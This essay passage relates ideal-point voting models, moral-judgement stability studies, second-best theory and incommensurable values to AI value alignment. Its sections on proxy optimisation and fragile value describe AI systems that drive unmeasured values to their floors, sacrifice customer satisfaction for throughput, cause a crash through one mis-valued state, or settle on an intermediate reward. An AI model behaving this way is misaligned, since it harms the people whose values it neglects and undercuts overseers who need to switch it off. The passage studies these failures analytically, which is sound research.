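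To see how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in fifteen policy areas were entirely unrelated, along with 10,000 people whose views one axis explained partly or completely. Of the people with unrelated views, the model wrongly placed about three-quarters on the axis. Broockman and Lauderdale also cite other research in which a single axis explained about 30% of the variation in opinions in one analysis, and about 25% of the variation that persisted over time in another. These figures are shares of variation, not of people, so we can't compare them directly with the 73%. But the simulation alone shows that 73% is not a reliable estimate. The checks by Fowler and colleagues make it likely that some people in the middle are real centrists, but don't show how many.

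### Two peaks, or a side to take

Even when people agree on what the axis is, they may dislike its middle. The political scientist Patrick Egan studied such cases with specially designed national surveys in *"Do Something" Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* (2014). When a problem seemed serious and current policy seemed to be failing, many Americans preferred both a liberal and a conservative reform to the moderate status quo, so their preferences had two peaks on the left–right axis. Such preferences were less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal, and became more common when outside events made the public more worried about the problem.

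A voter's preferences can have two peaks over policies but only one peak, or none, over the underlying values. Suppose the liberal reform is at −1, the status quo at 0 and the conservative reform at 1, and a second axis measures how much the government does about the problem, with both reforms at 1 and the status quo at 0. A voter with an ideal point at (−0.5, 1) who gives the second axis three times the weight of the first has weighted squared distances of 0.25 from the liberal reform, 2.25 from the conservative reform and 3.25 from the status quo. The voter leans left but prefers either reform to the status quo. Preferences on the second axis could well be monotone, since voters who want a problem solved rarely want it only partly solved. This also suggests why double peaks are rarer when people disagree about the goal, because they then share no second axis on which both reforms are better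 than the status quo.

A more radical alternative, the directional theory that George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald proposed in 1989, does not use distance at all. In this theory, an issue has two sides and a neutral point between them. Voters take a side, with more or less intensity, and favour candidates who take the same side strongly. A voter's utility on one issue is the voter's position multiplied by the candidate's, both measured from the neutral point. A voter at 2 gets a utility of 2 from a candidate at 1 and 10 from a candidate at 5, and so prefers the candidate at 5. By distance, the same voter would prefer the candidate at 1. Rabinowitz and Macdonald added that voters reject candidates who seem too extreme, so support does not rise without limit.

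They found that the directional model predicted Americans' ratings of candidates better than distance did. Jeffrey Lewis and Gary King later showed that the comparison depends on statistical assumptions that could not be tested with the survey data, and that different assumptions favour different theories. Experiments avoid some of this difficulty because the researcher decides where the candidates stand. In 2008 Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling reported a survey experiment that used cases where the theories predict different choices. Voting by distance was about four times as common as directional voting, and twice as common as a third pattern, in which voters assume that politicians will achieve only part of what they promise.

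The experiment is better evidence than the earlier surveys, and it favours ideal points, at least for policy. The directional theory may fit moral questions better than policy questions, because people more often see moral questions as having a right side and a wrong side. For example, someone who mildly opposes the death penalty may prefer a candidate who passionately opposes it to one who is almost neutral. Within the acceptable range, the directional formula is monotone in the candidate's position, like a linear reward model, so it has no peak there.

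### Can discussion create a shared axis?

People might lack a common axis only because they haven't thought about an issue. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine deliberative polls. In each poll, a random sample of citizens answered a questionnaire, spent a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answered again. The polls included thirteen questions on which participants ranked three to five options.

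For each question, List and colleagues looked for the left-to-right order of the options that gave the largest share of participants single-peaked rankings. For any given order of k options, 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings without ties are single-peaked. If no participant reports ties, the share for the best order is therefore at least two-thirds for three options, one-third for four, and two-fifteenths for five.

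| Question | Options | Lowest possible share | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Ways to meet electricity needs, Texas (HL&P) | 4 | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (CPL) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (SWEPCO) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
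| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

(The British share is below the minimum because some participants ranked options as tied.)

The share rose by an average of about 10 percentage points across all thirteen questions. It rose by 14 points on the seven questions that had received little public attention and did not rise on the three most prominent ones. It rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among those who knew less. On average, participants' first choices became slightly more varied. List and colleagues conclude that discussion helps people agree on what is at issue between them.

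The Texas questions about goals are the closest of the thirteen to questions about values. Participants ranked goals such as low cost, environmental quality and new jobs, and these rankings were among the least single-peaked, even after a weekend of debate. On the two lists with five goals, the best line then fitted only 36% and 33% of participants. List and colleagues point out that such goals have no natural order from left to right. Levels of airport service are easy to arrange on a line, but it is hard to say whether jobs lie between cost and the environment. If an alignment target consists of several values of this kind, experience with policy scales gives little reason to expect them to fit on one axis.

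Discussion can also make matters worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberators who rationally adjust their preferences in response to one another. The deliberators' preferences tended to become nearly single-plateaued, which is like single-peaked except that neighbouring options can tie for best. But when the deliberators were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences, such as majorities that prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. This happened whether or not they came to agree on an axis. The simulations therefore show that discussion doesn't guarantee the improvement seen in the deliberative polls, although they don't show how biased real people are.

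### Comparing wrongs in pairs

Direct evidence on moral judgement looks rather different. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of short stories about wrongdoing to 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States, and asked which act was worse. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. The 74 stories covered harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and degrading behaviour. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to score the severity of each act.

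People on the left and the right scored the acts very similarly, with a correlation of 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.91 in the United States. The correlation was still 0.82 between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and those who called themselves strongly conservative. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared general statements from a questionnaire on moral principles. For example, they chose whether harm to someone or disrespect for authority mattered more to their moral thinking. The correlation between left and right on these statements was only 0.37, and the data were compatible with anything from about zero to 0.68.

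If everyone ranked the acts in the same order, their preferences would be single-peaked, because that order could serve as the line, with the least serious act as everyone's peak. Groups came close to this case, since their average judgements were highly correlated. But averages can hide differences between individuals, and each person made only six comparisons, so individuals may still have ranked the acts very differently. The stories also avoided openly political subjects, on which people would probably have disagreed more.

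More importantly, the experiment could not have found an inner peak. A severity score has a best end by construction, and the acts differ in kind, not in the amount of some feature. To look for a peak, researchers would have to vary one morally relevant feature in steps, from too little to too much, and have people rank the results. They could ask how strictly a parent should punish a child, or how much of a painful diagnosis a doctor should volunteer. If most people put their favourite in the middle and ranked the rest in order on either side, that would be direct evidence of single-peaked moral preferences. Neither the comparison of wrongs nor the deliberative polls were designed for this, so they provide at most indirect evidence about moral peaks.

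The difference between the two experiments still matters for locating an ideal point, because the distance between two people's values depends partly on the question. A developer may find liberals and conservatives far apart when asking users about principles, but close together when asking about particular acts.

### Does the ideal stay in place?

An ideal point is useful as a target only if it is fairly stable over time. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked the same people about six sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In one dilemma, a person could stop a runaway railway car from killing five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Their answers were about as stable as answers to questionnaires about ordinary moral principles, although Rehren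 had expected them to change more because the dilemmas are designed to be difficult.

Rehren also examined whether people who changed their answers had changed their minds for a reason. If they had, the new answers should usually last until the third wave, and open-minded people should change their answers more often. The changes were hard to explain this way, so at least some of them probably came from something other than reflection.

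Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied choices that an AI system might have to make. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, including life years gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

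On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Values that do not change at all could produce both results. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two patients stay fixed at 2.2 apart still chooses the lower-scoring patient about 10% of the time. The answer changes more often when the scores are closer.

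Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in the values themselves by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions. The predictions for a given person matched less closely as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Models fitted to 60 noisy answers would make somewhat different predictions even if the person's values were fixed, so the decline over time is better evidence of real change than the fact that the predictions differ.

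The averages don't show how much people differed. Keswani and colleagues classed 147 participants as relatively stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 as relatively unstable in both. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In three of four tests, errors for this group also increased with the number of questions since training. Many participants in the stable group changed too, relying more and more on the feature they considered most important. They might have been settling on a considered view, or getting tired and taking a shortcut.

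Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but that the developer often can't tell which it was from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. Averaging the sessions doesn't solve the problem, because if someone decides halfway through that a patient's criminal record should not count, the average still gives the record about half its old weight, which is not what the person believed at either time.

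## Is an outcome closer to the ideal always a better one?

Suppose a developer knows a user's ideal point and that point is fixed. The developer still needs a metric to rank options by their distance from it. In the user's own metric, a nearer option is better by definition, so the claim that closer is better is informative only if the developer can specify the metric without already knowing how the user ranks everything. This is difficult because the metric determines every trade-off between values.

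### Weights and exchange rates

With weights w₁ and w₂ on two values, the squared distance from the ideal is

w₁(x₁ − a₁)² + w₂(x₂ − a₂)²

and the exchange rate between the values is

w₁(x₁ − a₁) / w₂(x₂ − a₂)

For small changes, this ratio is the number of points of the second value that are worth as much as one point of the first. The user with the worrying symptom has an ideal answer at 7 for candour and 6 for caution. Answer C, at (5, 5), falls short by two points and one point, so with equal weights a little more candour is worth twice as much as the same amount of caution. For an answer at (6.9, 5), the ratio is 0.1, and a little more candour is worth only a tenth as much. (The formula also assumes that an exchange rate always exists, which people who believe in incommensurable values deny.)

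So in this model, whether candour matters more than caution depends partly on how far each is from its ideal, and each matters less as it gets closer. If candour drops from 5 to 4.9, the squared distance grows by 0.41, but if it drops from its ideal of 7 to 6.9, the squared distance grows by only 0.01. This suits a patient who has heard nearly everything and has little use for one more detail, but not someone who thinks the first lie is the worst, because the first small departure from perfect honesty adds almost nothing to the squared distance. Adding the weighted distances without squaring them keeps the trade-off between the two values constant at w₁/w₂, but then the tenth lie is no worse than the first.

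Beyond the ideal, the ratio changes sign. At (9, 5) the user wants less candour and more caution.

With equal weights, the user ranked the three answers A, C, B. If candour has a weight of 4, the squared distances become 16 for A, 9 for B and 17 for C, so the ranking is B, A, C. B moves from last to first even though the answers and the ideal stay the same. Much of the model's moral content is therefore in the metric, and a developer who asks people only for their ideals will miss it.

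A developer who leaves the weights out still sets them implicitly by choosing the units. If the developer measures candour from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, every miss on candour becomes ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large. "Equal weights" then makes candour count for much more relative to caution than it did before, and nothing about candour or caution makes one pair of units neutral.

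### When the best level of one value depends on another

The formula so far treats preferences as separable: how much caution the user wants does not depend on how candid the answer is. But many people would want more warnings in a blunter answer. A cross term can represent this. If d₁ and d₂ are the misses on candour and caution, the squared distance becomes

w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + 2c·d₁d₂

With both weights at 1 and c at −0.5, the three answers score 4, 9 and 3, so C is now the best. Changing the weights alone could not rank C above A. C ranks first because it falls short on both values, so its warnings stay roughly in proportion to its bluntness.

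The best level of caution now depends on candour. It is a₂ − (c/w₂)d₁, so if candour is fixed at 9, the user prefers caution at 7 rather than 6. An answer at (9, 7) scores 3, which is better than the 4 scored by A at (9, 6). The two answers are equally candid and A matches the ideal on caution, so someone who checked each value separately would wrongly prefer A.

Stoetzer and Zittlau (2015), in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, looked for such interactions in elections. The spatial model included cross terms when theorists stated it in 1970, but most later applications left them out. Stoetzer and Zittlau put them back and estimated voters' weights on economic and cultural axes in the Netherlands in 1979, the United States in 2008 and Germany in 2009. In all three, c was positive, which means that voters treated the two axes as partial or complete substitutes.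 For example, a voter in the centre may have to choose between two parties to the right on economics, one that shares the voter's position on culture and one that is more liberal. The voter prefers the more liberal party, even though the other is nearer by ordinary distance.

The evidence is strongest for the Netherlands and weakest for Germany, where the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Adding the cross term hardly improved the predictions of individual votes. The share predicted correctly rose from 49% to 50% in the Netherlands and from 75% to 76% in the United States, and stayed at 60% in Germany. The weights changed much more. Without the cross term, Dutch voters seemed not to care about culture, which had a weight of 0 against 0.73 for economics. With it, the weights were 0.38 and 0.92. In the American data, culture seemed to matter more than economics, but the difference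 was no longer statistically significant once the cross term was added.

In simulations where the true weights were both 1 and the parties' positions on the two axes were positively correlated, leaving out a moderate interaction of −0.6 cut the estimated weights to about half their true size, while leaving out one of 0.6 inflated them by about 80%. A developer who estimates a metric from people's choices could therefore predict those choices well and still be badly wrong about how much people care about each value. The problem extends beyond voters, since Binding and Stoetzer (2022) found non-separable preferences among legislators in the US Senate and the European Parliament.

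In the cross term, c² must be smaller than w₁w₂, because otherwise some answers away from the ideal would score as well as the ideal or better. With both weights at 1 and c at −2, an answer at (8, 7) would score 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, which is better than the supposed ideal's score of 0. The Dutch estimate is almost at this limit, where a miss on one axis can completely cancel a miss on the other, so voters behave as if they had one axis even though they have opinions on two.

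A cross term also does no more than a change of axes could do. The formula in the example can be rewritten as

d₁² + d₂² − d₁d₂ = ¼(d₁ + d₂)² + ¾(d₁ − d₂)²

so this user has separable preferences about the total of candour and caution and about the balance between them, and gives balance three times the weight. Coombs's finding about families has the same form, with an ideal number of children and an ideal balance between the sexes. But some interactions don't disappear on any straight axes. A user might want extra warnings in very blunt answers, where they soften the news, and also in very guarded ones, where they are the only useful content. The best level of caution then falls and rises again as candour increases, whereas a cross term can only move it in a straight line. And because the formula is still a norm, it cannot represent the patient who finds a half-truth worse than both the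 whole truth and an open refusal.

### How fast should the loss grow?

The shape of the loss doesn't change the ranking or the exchange rates, but it does change which risks are worth taking.

Suppose an assistant can either give an answer that is certain to be two units from the ideal, or take a gamble that is equally likely to land exactly on the ideal or four units away. With a squared loss, the user prefers the certain answer, because its loss is 4 and the gamble's average loss is 8. With a Gaussian utility of e^(−d²/2), the certain answer is worth 0.14 and the gamble 0.50 on average, so the user prefers the gamble. Utility falls so little between two units and four that the chance of reaching the ideal outweighs the drop.

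The nearly Gaussian curve that Carroll and colleagues found in Congress also fitted votes in the US Supreme Court, the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and the California legislature. They connect it with experiments in which people judged how similar sounds or lights were. Perceived similarity fell steeply at first as the differences grew, then levelled out. If political preferences are judgements of similarity to an ideal, we would expect them to level out too, far from the ideal.

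Building this tail into an AI system would be a mistake. Legislators rarely choose between a bad law and a catastrophe, and their votes are not choices between gambles. A legislator who is far from both alternatives may vote for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a favour to a colleague, which would make the tail look flat even if the legislator cared a great deal about the difference. Carroll and colleagues treat the curve as a summary of how positions translate into votes, not as a literal description of what legislators feel.

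They also estimated a separate curve for each senator from 1999 to 2007 and each Supreme Court justice from 1953 to 2008. People with more extreme ideal points generally had more sharply peaked curves, meaning that they chose the nearer alternative more reliably. They may have cared more about policy or been less open to other influences, but the votes alone don't show which. Either way, the same distance predicts different behaviour for different people.

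### The theory of the second best

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that an outcome closer to the ideal is always better. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy whose best state requires several conditions to hold at once. They argued that if one condition cannot be met, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others, even where that is still possible. The best attainable state, called the second best, usually departs from the ideal in several ways.

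For example, suppose buyers will pay 12 − q per unit for a factory product when q units are made. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage through pollution. The net benefit to society is then 6q − q²/2, which peaks at 18 when output is 6 units. Producers make 6 units when competition pushes the price down to their costs and a tax of 4 per unit includes the damage in those costs. With competition but no tax, the price falls to 2 and output rises to 10. A monopolist restricts output to raise the price, and makes 5 units without the tax and 3 with it.

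| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Competition | 10 | 18 |

The state that violates both conditions has a net benefit of 17.5, higher than either state that violates only one. If the tax is politically impossible, breaking up the monopoly brings the economy one step closer to the ideal but reduces the net benefit to 10, because the monopolist's restriction of output happens to prevent most of the excess pollution.

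Yet distance from an ideal point describes this example perfectly if the axis is output. The net benefit equals 18 − (q − 6)²/2, so outputs of 5, 3 and 10 units rank in order of their distance from 6. The theorem therefore leaves room for an ideal point, but it shows that getting closer to the ideal on the features people use to describe it may not be an improvement. To find the right axis here, an economist has to know how competition and the tax jointly affect output, and with that knowledge they can compare the four states directly.

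The words "in general" allow exceptions. If a user's preferences are separable and the obstacle does not restrict the other values, the targets for those values stay the same. For example, the user without a cross term still wants caution at 6 when candour is stuck at 9. Economists disagree about what to do when they don't know whether a case is an exception. Yew-Kwang Ng recommended following the ideal rules where information is poor, and Lipsey replied that there is no general presumption in favour of either those rules or the status quo.

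*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem applies not only to markets and policies but also to the choice of abstract normative principles. If an alignment target consists of several principles that work well only together, a system that follows most of them may behave worse than one that follows fewer.

### Approximating an ideal

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about justice. Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that an option can resemble the ideal more closely than another does and still be worse. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does. Sen also argued that people can compare two unjust societies without knowing what a perfectly just one would be like, much as they can compare the heights of two mountains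 without knowing that Everest is the highest.

Robert Goodin made a related point in 1995 with an example about cars. A buyer whose ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce may prefer an old black Rolls-Royce to a new silver car of an ordinary make, even though the ordinary car has two of the three ideal features. This rules out counting features as a measure of distance, but the spatial model can still account for the preference by giving make more weight than age and colour together, which puts the old Rolls-Royce nearer to the ideal. No weight or norm on an axis from white to red can account for Sen's wine example, because the mixture lies between the other two options and yet comes last.

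Gerald Gaus developed the objection in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as places in a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. If the features of a society contribute to justice independently, the landscape is one smooth hill. If they interact strongly, it is rugged, with many peaks and valleys, and two neighbouring societies can differ greatly in how just they are. The factory's table is a small example of a rugged landscape, because each single reform from monopoly without a tax leads downhill, although the highest point is two reforms away.

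Gaus drew a dilemma from this picture. On a smooth hill, people can improve their society by going uphill, so they don't need to know where the top is. On a rugged landscape, knowing where the top is could help them avoid getting stuck on a lower peak, but the top may be far away, and people have reliable knowledge only of societies similar to their own. They then have to choose between making improvements they are fairly sure of and pursuing an ideal they may have misjudged.

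The spatial model assumes that the landscape is a smooth hill with the ideal point at the top. If so, a developer can make small changes and keep those that users prefer, without estimating the ideal point. An estimate would still help predict how users would judge untried options. But if the landscape is rugged, those predictions are the least trustworthy part of the model.

Defenders of ideal theory have replied that an ideal is meant to set a long-term goal, not to measure progress. John Rawls held that a theory of the perfectly just society is the basis for dealing with injustice systematically. A. John Simmons added in 2010 that a reform that makes society more just today may prevent greater justice later, and that only someone who knows the long-term goal can tell. In the factory example, a government that knows it can eventually reach 18 might rightly break up the monopoly and accept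 10 for a while, provided it expects to introduce the tax soon afterwards. In *Utopophobia* (2020), David Estlund agrees that it is a fallacy to infer that approximating an ideal must be good, but argues that a theory of justice can be true and worth knowing even if it gives no practical guidance.

These are good reasons to keep ideals, but none of them supports ranking options by their distance from an ideal. Simmons's argument even counts against doing so, since the best next step towards an ideal may be neither the most just option available nor the one that most resembles that ideal.

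### Values missing from the space

All of this assumes that every value has an axis. If the developer leaves one out, its weight is effectively zero, and an answer at (7, 6) scores as perfect even if its medical content is false. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such an omission could ruin the future. He imagines a powerful mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. This future would match the human ideal on most axes, but people would find it almost worthless. Yudkowsky claims that several values, though not all, are like boredom in that losing just one of them would destroy all value.

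The essay gives only examples, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a model. In it, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give an AI system a proxy, a simplified goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as it can.

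If the system settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with high diversity and well-being, and the floor for each attribute is zero.

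| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

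Their main theorem depends on a compactness condition, which roughly requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or very bad. If the condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy to which this result does not apply.

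Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the floors may not be low enough. Suppose utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. That is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a slight gain if it began at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, even though no beauty is left.

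Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, such as a Gaussian curve. It would be odd if a proxy could do harm only where things can get worse without end. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another. Like the original theorem, this result concerns the long run, and we can't tell from it how soon the harm begins.

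The assumption that more of every attribute is always better also matters. If the proxy for the recommendation service had an ideal point at 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement, the system could not improve its score by raising either one past the midpoint. Nothing would push diversity and well-being down, but nothing would protect them either, because the proxy could still reach its maximum with both at zero. The designers would still have to know that 5 is the right target. With a target of 7 for each, the system would do nearly all of the damage shown in the last row of the table.

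An attribute can also reach a high level without being part of the goal. In the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, one objection to Yudkowsky is that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Values might similarly survive as by-products of something the system pursues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this by assuming that every attribute uses up resources, so a system always gains by cutting the ones its proxy omits. How fragile a value is therefore depends partly on whether it competes with the proxy for resources or is a by-product of pursuing it.

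Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: preventing the system from changing the attributes that its proxy omits, and letting people replace the proxy as circumstances change. They prove that combining the two can reach the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to stop the system when things seem to be getting worse and then try a better proxy. For this, people need only a sense of whether the world is improving, not a measurement of its distance from an ideal, but the system must let them switch it off.

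### The right values at the wrong rates

A system can value everything people value and still choose badly if it trades those values off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that always wants more of each attribute people care about, but weighs the attributes differently. Suppose people's utility is 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 10, people would choose (10, 0), with a utility of 20. The system chooses (0, 10), which gives them only 10. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, the best utility is 22.4 and the system's choice gives 17.9, a loss of about a fifth. The loss is much larger under the straight-line limit because the system gives up all of a to get more b.

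Cross and colleagues prove that for any efficient state, meaning one in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some system of this kind will end up there or as near to it as possible. So a system that values everything people value can still produce a state that is terrible for them, if that state is efficient. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

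A system can agree with people about nearly everything and still choose the worst outcome. Suppose a railway junction has four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A system that agrees exactly about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and one such error is still enough to cause a crash. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a less contrived error, in which the reward wrongly includes a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate state. If the real goal is worth 100 but can be reached only once every thousand steps, pursuing it earns 0.1 per step. A mistaken reward of 5 per step for staying at the intermediate state is enough to keep the system there permanently.

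Such examples prove that catastrophic errors exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish how often training would produce such a system, and that some of the proxies they construct are unnatural. Training might rarely produce a system that is right about every railway setting except the crash. The reward for the intermediate state is more worrying, because people often praise progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself.

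If the spatial model were true and the ideal point within reach, small errors would do little harm. With equal weights, a system that aimed at (7.5, 6.5) instead of (7, 6) would miss the ideal by a squared distance of only 0.5, less than any of the three original answers. Wrong weights alone would do no harm, because every metric puts the ideal point at distance zero. Wrong weights can do harm, however, when the ideal is out of reach. If A, B and C are the only possible answers and the user's true weight on candour is 4, a developer who assumes equal weights will choose A, at a true squared distance of 16, even though B is at 9.

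## What happens when two values have no common measure?

A developer can choose the wrong weights only if right ones exist. So far, we have assumed that the user with the worrying symptom has a true weight on candour, even if the developer doesn't know it. But many philosophers think that some pairs of values have no exchange rate. If candour and caution are such a pair, there is no correct number of points of caution that a point of candour is worth, and no amount of questioning the user would reveal one.

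### Incommensurable, incomparable, on a par or vague

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) distinguish incommensurable values from incomparable options. Liberty and equality are incommensurable if they have no common measure. Studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Values can be incommensurable without making every pair of options incomparable. For example, an answer that does better on both candour and caution is the better answer, even if the two values have no common measure.

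In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options "incommensurable" when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He thought that reason then permits either choice and the person simply picks one. He also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something, since people who would weigh a friendship against a sum of money do not understand what friendship is.

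Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared. In her view, they stand in a fourth relation, parity, which holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) gives the example of two job candidates. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. Each is better in some way that matters, and they differ greatly in kind, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

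John Broome attributes the same cases to vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that Arun is the better hire. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out options that are definitely incommensurable. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on that argument and presents a formal model that allows both.

Chang objects that people may settle a vague case by stipulation, for example by deciding whether a borderline vehicle counts as a bus, but a court choosing a foster home should not toss a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests. A defender of vagueness could reply that the stakes explain the difference, because we have good reason to think hard about where to draw a line when a child's future depends on it.

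### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone thinks that neither of two careers is better. If the careers are equally good, adding ten pounds to the salary of the first should make it the better one. But many people would find the choice just as hard after the raise. If they are right, the careers were not equally good to begin with.

Chang also uses an example about two teas, because people may lack information about the careers but know better than anyone how a tea tastes to them. Someone may find neither the jasmine nor the rooibos tastier, and still find neither tastier when offered a slightly better jasmine. Chang cites a 2017 study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter as evidence that ordinary people make such judgements.

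The argument becomes a proof when we apply it to the spatial model. Let D(x) be the distance of option x from the ideal point, so that x is better than y exactly when D(x) < D(y). Let x⁺ be a slightly improved version of x. A person makes three judgements:

1. Neither x nor y is better than the other.
2. x⁺ is better than x.
3. x⁺ is not better than y.

Distances are real numbers, so if neither D(x) nor D(y) is smaller, they are equal. The second judgement means that D(x⁺) < D(x), so D(x⁺) < D(y). This makes x⁺ better than y, which contradicts the third judgement.

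The proof assumes only that D gives each option one real number, so changing the weights, adding axes or moving the ideal point cannot help. The scores of a reward model have the same problem, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not avoid it. If x and y have equal scores, the formula implies that the person chooses x⁺ over y as often as over x. But someone might choose the improved jasmine over the original nearly every time and choose it over the rooibos only half the time.

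A developer could try to keep the single distance by adding a threshold, so that one option counts as better only if it is nearer to the ideal point by some minimum amount. Then x⁺ would not have to count as better than y. But the same threshold could also prevent x⁺ from counting as better than x, even though x⁺ is just x with a small improvement and nothing made worse.

Another reply is that one option really is better and the person does not know which. The first judgement is then false, and a single distance may still exist. This is surely true of many hard choices, but less convincing for the teas. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects instead that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Perhaps neither tea is definitely tastier, but that is a weaker claim than saying that definitely neither is tastier.

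Even without that objection, the argument would not establish parity, because the teas might be incomparable. To show that such options are comparable, Chang has used a chain of small steps. Mozart was clearly a better artist than some very bad painter, so those two are comparable. If we improve the painter a little at a time, we eventually reach Michelangelo. If no small improvement can make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". It resembles the ancient argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, because removing one grain never makes the difference.

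For value alignment, the dispute between parity, incomparability and vagueness matters less than whether every hard comparison is hard only because we don't know how the values compare. If so, a single true distance may exist, but otherwise no single distance is definitely the right one.

### Several metrics at once

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz points out that the small-improvement argument does not rule out more complex numerical representations, such as giving each item several numbers. In the spatial model, we can do this by measuring distance with several metrics and counting one option as better than another only if it is nearer to the ideal point under all of them.

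Suppose the user's ideal answer is still at (7, 6). Caution has a weight of 1, but the user cannot say whether the weight of candour should be 1 or 4. A⁺ is a slightly less blunt version of A. The squared distances are as follows.

| Answer | Position | Candour weight 1 | Candour weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| A⁺ | (8.9, 6) | 3.61 | 14.44 |
| B | (7, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 17 |

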